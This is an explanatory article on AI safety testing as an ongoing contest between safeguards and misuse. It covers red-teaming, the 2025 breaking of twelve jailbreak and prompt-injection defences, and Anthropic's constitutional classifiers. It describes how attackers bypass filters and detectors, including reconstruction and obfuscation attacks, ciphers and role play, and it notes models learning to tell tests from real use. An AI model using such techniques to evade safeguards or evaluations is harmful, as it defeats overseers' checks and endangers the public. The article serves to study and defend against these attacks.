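# AI safety testing as a continuing contest between safeguards and misuse

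## Safety testing as a continuing contest

Misuse of an AI model means using it to do harm, such as breaking into a computer network or getting help with a biological weapon. Companies that release capable models try to prevent misuse with measures called safeguards, and most use several kinds together. They train the model to refuse harmful requests. They run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests or answers and block those flagged as harmful. They may also restrict who can use a model, and after release they watch for signs of misuse. Security engineers call this combination defence in depth, since an attacker has to defeat every layer. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces the usual picture of it, slices of Swiss cheese lined up so that one covers the holes in another.

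A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Companies, governments and independent researchers try to find jailbreaks before malicious users do by red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with its owner's consent or for the public good, to find its weaknesses. The name comes from American war games, in which "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams". Cybersecurity specialists borrowed the term and AI testers took it from them, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explained in 2025 after a workshop on AI testing.

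Companies repair the weaknesses that red teams find, and attackers look for others. On one view of AI safety, this exchange has no natural end, so no test before release can settle whether a model is safe, and testing has to continue for as long as anyone can use the model. A company that accepts this view needs a permanent testing staff and a way to release repairs quickly, and a regulator who accepts it cannot rely on a single test.

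### One turn of the cycle

A round of the contest begins when someone finds an attack that works. The discovery may come from a hired red team, an outside researcher, a program that generates attacks, or an employee reading logs of real misuse.

The company then has to judge how serious the attack is. Much depends on uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools and sources already give. A jailbreak that yields only what a search engine would is far less urgent than a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in that domain. Uplift is hard to judge from a transcript. In a cyberattack, it depends on the attacker's expertise, how the attacker uses the model and the network under attack, and CSET points out that red-teaming the model by itself leaves out the network.

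Engineers then make a repair, which may involve retraining the model, adjusting a classifier or removing a tool that the model could use. Repairs can easily be too narrow, because blocking one malicious prompt may leave its paraphrases working, as Majumdar and Chavan (2026) observe in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. A repair that is too broad produces false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguard blocks or flags.

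After the repair, the testers rerun the old attacks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning every discovered attack into an automated test that each new version must pass before release. Software engineers call such a collection of tests a regression suite. It is needed because later changes can undo protection. Further training for an unrelated purpose can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and a new tool can open a new route for attack. A regression suite is a static test, meaning that it uses a fixed list of known attacks. Passing it shows that those attacks still fail, but gives little information about the adaptive attacks that begin the next round of the contest. An attacker designs these against the particular defence and revises them after each failure.

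In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated most of this cycle. In each round, their software attacks the current model with three red-teaming methods, keeps the attacks that succeed and tries out ways of training the model to resist them. A retrained model replaces the old one only if it is safer, still follows instructions well and does not refuse too many harmless requests. The researchers held two methods back from training to test whether the protection carried over to unfamiliar attacks. For one of these, a multi-turn method called X-Teaming, the mean attack success rate (the share of attempts for which the safeguards fail) fell from 86.01% to 31.45% across four models. The rate for GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant commercial model in their comparison, was 56.69%.

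That is a large gain, and it suggests that repairs can stop attacks other than the ones they were made for. But an attack that played no part in training still succeeds 31% of the time. The search procedure and the evaluation stayed fixed from round to round while the model improved, so the experiment covers how defenders adapt better than how attackers do. Someone who studied the retrained models and built an attack for them would presumably succeed more often.

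### Why an adversary differs from a hazard

Attackers study an AI system's safeguards and target whatever those safeguards handle worst, so strengthening the safeguards changes the attacks. By contrast, an engineer can estimate the loads on a bridge, add a margin and expect the estimate to hold after the bridge opens, because wind and traffic do not change in response to a stronger girder.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes reliable programs from secure ones. A reliable program has to run on "Murphy's computer", where errors occur at random, and engineers have learned to build for that. A secure program has to run on "Satan's computer", where an intelligent opponent repeatedly tries to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time. Schneier took the second phrase from Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's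 Computer*, which discusses the protocols computers use to identify one another over a network. Such a protocol may consist of only two to five messages, yet people routinely found bugs in well-known protocols years after their publication. A language model accepts almost any text a person can type, so an opponent has far more inputs to try.

The difference also makes a safeguard's failure rate among ordinary users a poor guide to what an attacker will achieve. A safeguard that failed on one phrasing in a million would be very good against random error. But an attacker needs to find that phrasing only once, and can then use it until somebody notices, or post it for others to use.

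### Origins in computer security

Cryptographers faced this problem before AI testers did. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains it, provided that the key remains secret. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". For testers, the principle means that they should not rate a defence as stronger because attackers don't know how it works, since attackers may find out. The researchers who tested published AI defences with adaptive attacks in 2025 also assumed that the attacker knows the defence.

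The parallel with ciphers is imperfect in a way that favours the attacker. A good cipher concentrates everything that must stay secret in a short key, which its owner can easily change. A model's safeguards have no such key. They consist largely of the trained behaviour of very large systems, whose weak points nobody can list. If an attacker learns how these safeguards work, the company cannot quickly change them.

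The practice of testing, patching and testing again also has a long history, and its early results were discouraging. In the 1970s Lieutenant Colonel Roger Schell of the US Air Force served on "tiger teams", forerunners of today's red teams, which tried to break into computers that others had proposed as secure enough for sensitive information. According to Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, the teams found serious weaknesses every time, after a few hours or days of work. They even broke into Multics, which had the best security design of any system they tested. Honeywell, its manufacturer, then built a new version that corrected every implementation flaw the teams had reported, but the teams broke into that version through a flaw the corrections had introduced.

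Schell drew several lessons from this. New attackers tend to find new holes, even after earlier teams have found all they could. Most holes come from human oversight in a difficult design, so the fixes are likely to have holes too. Testing a computer against every possible program would take longer than the sun will burn. The designer must find every hole, while the enemy needs only one. Schell worried most that a tiger team would fail, because people would then take the failure as proof of security.

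Schell concluded that defenders should abandon the contest, because penetrating and patching was "not a promising security technique". He wanted the Air Force to build on a security kernel, a small core that controls access to information and that experts can analyse methodically. According to Cryptosmith's *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy*, he also became one of the original architects of the Orange Book, the American government's criteria for evaluating secure computers. Makers of ordinary commercial software mostly kept patching instead, and security updates are now routine.

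### The same idea applied to AI

Microsoft's red team set out eight lessons in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The last is that "the work of securing AI systems will never be complete". Two of the other lessons help explain why. Attackers do not need to compute gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes in its input, so the pool of possible attackers is large. Red-teaming also differs from safety benchmarking, which asks every model the same questions and so cannot adapt when attackers change their approach.

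A flaw in an AI model may also have no patch. Programmers can often fix a conventional security flaw with a small change to the code. Researchers have worked for over a decade on adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier mislabels them, but Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, report little progress. They liken such flaws to Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors that has no general patch. The computer industry manages Spectre by patching known exploits, making attacks harder and layering other defences around the processor. Sinha and colleagues want the same approach for AI, along with systems designed to stay secure even when the model is compromised.

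Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R2AI*, go further and make the contest the method. They divide existing work into "Make AI Safe", which adds safeguards to a finished model and patches them as they fail, and "Make Safe AI", which tries to build safety in from the start. Patching, they argue, always runs behind the attacker, while built-in safety struggles with dangers that nobody foresaw. Their alternative is safety by coevolution, on the model of an immune system that grows stronger through exposure to disease. It has three steps:

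1. At release, the system behaves verifiably within a defined safety margin.
2. Each upgrade trains the system against simulated attacks and real incidents, and must bring it back within the margin.
3. Developers repeat the second step indefinitely, so that safety grows along with capability.

If the system crosses a limit that the safety margin did not allow for, its developers stop it, redefine the margin and rebuild the system from a state they have verified.

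Like a mathematical induction, the scheme needs a first case. Unless someone can verify the margin at release, there is no known margin for the repeated loop to preserve. In *ReSI*, the follow-up from the same laboratory, Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each new model to have a lower attack success rate than the last, which tests for improvement but does not establish a margin. Sun and colleagues acknowledge another limit of the immune system as a model, which is that a species survives the deaths of individual animals while immunity develops, whereas one failure of a sufficiently dangerous AI system could be irreversible.

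### From incapable models to working safeguards

For some years developers could leave most of this aside by making a simpler argument, that a model that cannot do dangerous things is safe to release. Around the start of 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how that argument was becoming harder to make. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said that companies were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores, and the scores were no longer low. LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology, appeared in July 2024. By September OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on its questions about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, predicted that "inability arguments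 will fail over the next year".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would provide such help, but the companies could no longer argue that the models were safe because they lacked the ability. By August 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI, in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), described models as already highly capable in cyberattack and in the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive domains. It also reported that several leading models did not meet its minimal standard, which requires only reasonable protection against a set of readily accessible jailbreaks.

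The replacement argument is that the model could do harm but the safeguards will stop it. This claim is more fragile than a claim that the model is incapable of harm. To show inability, testers have to draw out the model's best performance, which is already hard, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it is getting harder as models learn to distinguish tests from real use. But a finding of inability depends mainly on the model, while a claim that safeguards hold also depends on everyone who will ever attack it. A new jailbreak posted publicly a month after release can make that claim false even if the model has not changed.

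### What red-teaming can show

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but even ten thousand failed attacks do not prove that there is none. CSET therefore treats a red-teaming result as a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions. It warns that when a company announces it will red-team a model for safety, the public often wrongly concludes that the model will be safe afterwards. Red-teaming measures a model's security, which improves only when developers repair the weaknesses found.

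Failed attacks provide some evidence that safeguards work, and statistics can quantify it. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind is, with 95% confidence, below about one in a thousand. This bound applies only to the kind of attempt tested. A red team chooses its scenarios by predicting which harms matter and how attackers will behave, and a real attacker may do something else. CSET suggests ways to make the results more informative, such as attacking an unguarded version of the model alongside the guarded one to measure how much the safeguards contribute, and testing whole systems instead of the model alone.

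Two recent theoretical works argue that a better safeguard could not make the search for weaknesses unnecessary. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem and concludes that every fixed set of guardrails lets some adversarial prompt through, but its proof establishes less than that. It shows that some truths about the length of the shortest program that would print a given prompt are unprovable, and a filter can recognise a harmful prompt without that information. A filter that blocks every prompt is also a counterexample to the conclusion, because it lets no attack through.

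*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides which programs an AI agent (a system that acts on a computer for its user) may run. It proves that, for any non-trivial definition of dangerous behaviour, no algorithm can block all the dangerous programs and only those, so any guardrail must miss some dangerous programs or block some safe ones. The theorem does not establish how many of these errors a guardrail must make, and in practice their number determines whether it is any good.

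Both results concern safeguards that never change. Majumdar and Chavan instead consider a defender who keeps finding and fixing weaknesses. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding each unrepaired one. Suppose also that every attack found gets an effective repair and no repair is ever lost. The probability that any attack still works after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. With a million attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, about 1,700 rounds give 95% confidence that none is left. With only a thousand attacks, it still takes about 1,000 rounds. If the chance of discovery falls to 0.1%, it takes about 17,000 rounds for a million attacks.

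The number of attacks therefore matters far less than the chance of finding the most obscure one. Nobody knows that chance for a real model. It may be zero for a type of attack that no tester has thought of, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. The assumption that N stays fixed is also doubtful, since longer conversations and new tools keep making new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that when the set of possible attacks keeps growing, a defender may eventually block each attack and still have some attack open at every moment. Under those conditions, continued testing can make real progress without the system ever becoming secure.

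People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Those who see safety as a continuing contest would put resources into faster discovery and repair, and would judge a developer by how well it keeps both up. Supporters of certification before release want a one-time decision, against a fixed standard, that a system is safe enough to release; otherwise, they argue, the public bears the risk while the developer learns. Supporters of security by design share Schell's impatience with patching and would limit what a system can do even after an attacker has fooled the model. The positions can be combined, and *R2AI* calls for both a verified margin at release and endless updating, but each depends on a different condition. The continuing contest is worthwhile only if repairs last and each new attack takes more effort to find than the one before, certification only if the certificate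 still describes the system some months later, and security by design only if the limited system remains useful enough for people to choose it.

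## Twelve published defences broken in 2025

Researchers spent years trying to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples before anyone tried to protect chatbots, and they kept breaking one another's defences. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten of the methods they tested for detecting altered images. One method caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker did not know it was there. When the attacker targeted the protected model, every attempt succeeded, and the pictures needed only about 10% more alteration.

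A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven spoiled the gradients that standard attacks follow, which stopped those attacks without making the classifier much harder to fool. The researchers bypassed six of the seven completely and the other partially.

By 2020 nearly all papers proposing new defences included adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless broke all thirteen defences it selected, using only well-known tools. Researchers had often tested their defence with an attack designed for an earlier one, without reworking the attack. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and the paper concluded that adaptive attacks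 cannot be automated.

One approach that has held up is adversarial training, which generates fresh attacks throughout training and teaches the classifier to resist them. But according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other kinds of alteration and reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

In February 2025 *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counted more than 50 defences that adaptive attacks had broken. It predicted that language models would not see the same pattern, because they cost so much to run, and the known attacks were so inefficient, that few outsiders would check anyone's defence. The prediction proved wrong within the year. Zhan and colleagues soon bypassed eight defences at success rates above 50%, as *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026)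 recounts, and in October Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their paper's fourteen authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the February paper was still right that such work takes resources.

### How the researchers attacked

Some of the twelve defences target jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. The others target prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as an email, to make the system act against its user.

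Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model:

- With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients.
- With black-box access to scores, the attacker can only send inputs, but sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs.
- With generation-only access, the attacker sees just the finished text, as a customer of a chatbot does.

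An attacker's access to the model is separate from their knowledge of the defence, which Carlini and Wagner graded in 2017 from none to perfect. An attacker may have read the paper describing a defence but see only the model's replies. Later work tends to specify both access and knowledge. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, the adaptive attacker knows the defence's prompts and decision rules, cannot access its parameters and gets ten rounds of queries.

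The attacks came from four families. Gradient methods use the model's internals to work out which changes to a prompt would help the attack. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success. Search methods have a language model rewrite earlier attempts and keep the most promising. The fourth is human red-teaming, for which Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. In all four, the attacker makes an attempt, judges how well it went and revises it. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, and they used gradients against only one because gradient methods remain unreliable on text.

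### Results by type of defence

Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives the rates that Nasr and colleagues achieved with automated attacks. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, and AgentDojo is a simulated workplace in which an attack succeeds if the AI agent takes the action the attacker wanted.

| Type | Defence | Test | Success rate |
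|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | AgentDojo | above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | HarmBench | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | HarmBench | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Printing a set phrase | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | AgentDojo | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | AgentDojo | 90% |
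| Filtering | PromptGuard | AgentDojo | 94% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | AgentDojo | 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | AgentDojo | 71% |
| Secret detection | Data Sentinel | Swapping one task for another | bypassed in every case |
| Secret detection | MELON | AgentDojo | 95% |

Prompting defences add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and contestants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. RPO, which uses an automatically optimised prompt to prevent jailbreaks, did no better. The same kinds of attack worked with these defences as without them.

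The second group of defences retrains the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues liken this to image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect against new ones.

Among the filters, which are classifiers placed around the model, PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it also blocked useful work. An agent using Google's Gemini-2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without protection and 39% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

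The last two defences rely on something the attacker supposedly does not know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of tampering. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning found text that passed this check and still made the main model do the wrong task, with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same actions anyway, the instructions for them probably came from the untrusted material. On Meta's Llama-3.3 70B, a search attack designed without any knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time. An attack informed by the MELON paper succeeded 95% of the time, so keeping the design secret would have lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points.

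### Why the static tests misled

The problem is clearest in the results for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model. AgentDojo's standard static attack never succeeded against it, with or without a defence, so a defence that did nothing would have received a perfect score on this test. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model and between 47% and 81% of the time when a defence was added, depending on the defence.

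This is partly because static tests collect attacks that worked on earlier models, and developers of later models and defences can study those attacks or train on them. A low score may mean only that the defence blocks published attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) also points out that a fixed defence, unlike an adaptive attacker, learns nothing from the attacks it blocks. Adaptive jailbreaks defeated two current defences in its experiments, and the paper proposes one that learns from the attacks it encounters.

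Nasr and colleagues want anyone who proposes a defence to try hard to break it first, using attackers who know how it works and have ample computing power. Authors should attack their own defence by hand, since they know its weak points best, and release it in a form that others can easily attack. Companies should give human red teams full details of the defences in place. Researchers should also check automatic grading by hand. In the StruQ test, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence.

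These recommendations don't specify how much testing is enough, which is harder to decide for language models than it was for image models. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote, explains why. Image researchers agreed on limits, such as changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and had a clear definition of success and an efficient way to search for the worst case. An attacker on a language model can write anything, success depends on what counts as "harmful", and human experts often still beat the best algorithms. Testers therefore have no standard strongest attack to run, which makes it hard to certify a model against a fixed standard.

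### How far the result reaches

One objection is that the test conditions favoured the attackers. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed a large computing budget, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computing that would take. The search attack was allowed up to 800 queries per scenario, but when it succeeded, it used a median of 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. The feedback was more generous than the budget, since the search attack received a filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial service would have no reason to reveal. The reinforcement-learning attacks also started from a private model with no safety training, which most attackers do not have.

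The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. Some required getting a model to print a set phrase, others getting an agent to send an email to a stranger. GPT-5 Mini was also harder to break than the other models. Nasr and colleagues believe they could have broken it too with a larger budget, but they did not show this.

On the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attack attempted, the contestants' success rate was 100%, counting a scenario as beaten if at least one of them succeeded, and the search attack's was 69%. Of the three contestants who tried every scenario, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two scored below the search attack. Against MELON, only 0.0% to 2.4% of single submissions succeeded, depending on the model. With one version of Gemini-2.5 Pro, MELON cut the success rate from 11.1% to 0.4%. With Gemini-2.5 Flash, however,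 the success rate was higher with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%).

Which figure matters depends on what happens after an attack fails. If attackers can fail without consequences and they share their successes, the collective 100% is the right figure. But at a success rate of 0.4%, an attacker fails about 250 times for each success, and a company watching its logs might notice. The contestants also did not know which defences they faced, so the contest tested a weaker attacker than Nasr and colleagues recommend.

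The researchers also left out an important class of designs, in which an agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted material, because their attacks could not succeed in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that developers have tested this and other ways of enforcing rules outside the model mainly on static attacks, as the developers of the twelve defences did. They tried an adaptive attack on one such system, Progent, which checks each action against a list of permissions. Progent cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The result is encouraging but limited evidence, because it comes from a single handmade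 attack on a weak model.

### Replies and later defences

The researchers who built the broken defences have largely accepted the result, and some helped to produce it. Chawin Sitawarin, one of the main contributors to *The Attacker Moves Second*, had co-written StruQ. Jinyuan Jia, who co-wrote Data Sentinel, later took part in an independent retest at Pennsylvania State University, *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a small attacking model on only 100 examples and tested it against eight defences, five of them from the original twelve. None of the eight both resisted the attack and left the protected model useful.

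In their tests on a small version of MetaSecAlign, success depended heavily on the attacker's skill. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, static attacks succeeded at most 7% of the time, and three search methods succeeded between 11% and 21% of the time. PISmith succeeded 87% of the time on a single attempt and essentially always within ten attempts. A developer who had tried only the search methods could have truthfully reported that the defence withstood adaptive attacks about four times in five.

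The most substantial reply came from Berkeley, in *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026). David Wagner and Sizhe Chen co-wrote it, as they had StruQ and MetaSecAlign, and Wagner had also helped to break the image defences of 2017 and 2018. *SecOPD* concedes that MetaSecAlign fails and attributes the failure to its training, which scored each response as a whole and so could not deal properly with one that answered the user's question and also obeyed the attacker. The new method scores every token, or fragment of a word, separately. A copy of the original model receives the same task without the hidden instructions, and the training encourages tokens to which this copy assigns a high probability and discourages the rest.

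They compared the methods on one model, Qwen3.6-27B, and counted a PISmith attack as successful if any of ten attempts worked:

| Defence | Static attacks | Basic adaptive attack | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| MetaSecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

MetaSecAlign looked better under the basic adaptive attack than under the static attacks, so an attack labelled "adaptive" is not necessarily stronger. SecOPD's 9.0% is a real advance, since PISmith trained a new attacking model against it and the protected model's average score on ordinary tasks did not fall. But SecOPD's developers ran the test themselves, using one automated attack that predates the defence and no human attackers. Peng and colleagues say that stronger attacks may break it. SecOPD also works only where the system already knows which text to trust, and it does not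 protect against jailbreaks.

Other defences from 2026 have even lower reported attack success rates, but they were tested against weaker attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models under six adaptive attacks. The same attacks succeeded only about 32% and 14% of the time with no defence, and 12.5% and 5% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues had broken with a 96% success rate on a larger model. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) reports rates of 1.44% and 0.87% for two gradient attacks that worked about half the time on the undefended model. Attacks that usually fail on an undefended model cannot show much about how good a defence is. Testers could check for this problem by first trying their attacks on an undefended model and on a defence that others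 have already broken.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) proves that its defence restricts which actions the system may authorise, and no adaptive attacker got past that restriction in its tests. The proof does not cover the part of the defence that depends on the model's behaviour, which weakened modestly under attack. The trial was small, with 30 scenarios and a limit of ten attempts.

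### What follows for layered commercial systems

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in isolation, not layered systems such as those built around Anthropic's misuse classifiers. The results still undermine the common assumption that layers are safe if their combined miss rate is low. If two filters each independently miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1%. But an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through, and an adaptive attacker should do better.

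The researchers also ran a small test of layering. They tried seven of the other defences on both Llama-3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, which is the same model with protective training. For six of the seven, adding the second layer changed the search attack's success rate by no more than four percentage points. With MELON, the seventh, the rate fell from 95% to 84%. However, the attacker needed a median of two to six times as many queries. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that layers help most when they draw on independent signals, so that text written to get past one does not also get past the next.

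A complete commercial system might not fail at the same rates. Nasr and colleagues tested a commercial filter, Google's Model Armor, and several commercial models. They did not test a company's private classifiers together with its monitoring and its power to close accounts, a combination that could make a few dozen extra queries a serious obstacle for an attacker. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) did find a wide gap between static and adaptive test results in two of Anthropic's commercial Claude models. It also found that much of Fable 5's apparent resistance to adaptive search came from declining to engage, and that robustness varied by type of harm and could rise or fall from one version to the next.

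Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems have clearly protected users from harmful content, but complain that complexity and secrecy keep outsiders from testing such systems rigorously. They also think that average-case safety may be improving but that worst-case security has barely improved.

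## Anthropic's misuse classifiers, version by version

One layer of Claude's safeguards consists of classifiers meant to stop universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic has described these classifiers in enough detail for readers to follow them through several rounds of attack and repair. Government testers and hundreds of volunteers did much of the attacking, but nearly all the figures come from Anthropic.

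### How a constitutional classifier works

Each classifier starts from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts content into permitted and forbidden categories. For chemical weapons, the permitted categories include explaining school chemistry, and the forbidden ones include purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the classifiers block too much.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, turned such a list into working filters in four steps:

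1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model invents new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. These join the training set, along with a pool of harmless text.
4. The researchers train two language models on the result, one to judge requests and the other to judge answers.

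The input filter judges a request before Claude answers it. The output filter works while Claude is writing. After each token it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Early in training, the estimate at token t is the filter's current reading, pₜ. Training then shifts gradually towards the highest reading so far, using

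(1 − ω)pₜ + ω max(p₁, …, pₜ),

where ω rises from 0 to 1. The highest reading matches real use better, because a single reading above the threshold ends the answer for good, but training on it from the start can be unstable.

The method suits a contest with attackers because developers can respond to a new danger by editing the rules and generating fresh examples, without collecting real ones by hand.

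### The prototype and its cheaper successor

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype that favoured security over convenience. They invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for security flaws, and about 183 took an active part. Participants had to get the prototype to answer ten CBRN questions and could earn up to $15,000. An automated grader counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as many points for detail as an unguarded model's answers.

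In an estimated 4,720 hours of work, nobody got answers to all ten questions with one jailbreak. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had answers to more than five. Many of the best reports succeeded by exploiting the grader, either with innocent rewordings of the question or with very long answers that gained points through their length. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged an answer.

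The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result comes from a system that no company could have sold. For a second version, the researchers added categories of permitted content, reset the thresholds and used smaller models. They tested it with automated attacks on questions about chemical weapons, including types of attack they had left out of training. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

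That last figure amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to be statistically significant. It also applies to a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's full CBRN constitution, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. No human attackers had yet tried the version that needed less compute, so its 4.4% figure comes from a static test, the kind that overstated the strength of the twelve defences broken later that year.

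### The public challenge of February 2025

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to public attack for a week. Participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web announcement of the research, the 339 people who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

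The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants passed all eight levels. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the other two combined several jailbreaks. The most successful techniques included ciphers, role play, prompt injection and replacing telltale words with harmless ones.

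According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four participants needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even people who had passed seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, so a universal jailbreak did not work on every question without adjustment. On seven of the eight questions, successful answers contained less detail than an unguarded model's, though participants had little reason to improve an answer once it passed.

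Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. The grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, and in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly set them off. The argument about the grader is convincing for novices, but a trained chemist could judge many answers by reading them.

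By May 2025 Anthropic was using the classifiers in its products. The production versions were smaller than those in the challenge and had a lower target for false positives. Anthropic warned that they might be less robust, so it added other measures. More powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards, Anthropic offers a standing bounty of up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and contractors watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

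### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further testing showed that because each filter saw only one side of the conversation, attackers could hide harm in the connection between the two sides. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that did this. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful request through innocent material and have the model reassemble it. Output obfuscation attacks have the model disguise its answer, for example with code words that make sense only to someone who has read the request.

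The disguise makes the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Under two attacks of this type, it scored 49% and 32.3%. Cunningham and colleagues find the gap between those two scores worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability even less.

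Their first remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. They used their existing input filter for this, with no special training, so the improvement came largely from giving it both the request and the answer. Some of the improvement may have come from the filter's size, since it replaced a smaller output filter. The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the two separate filters.

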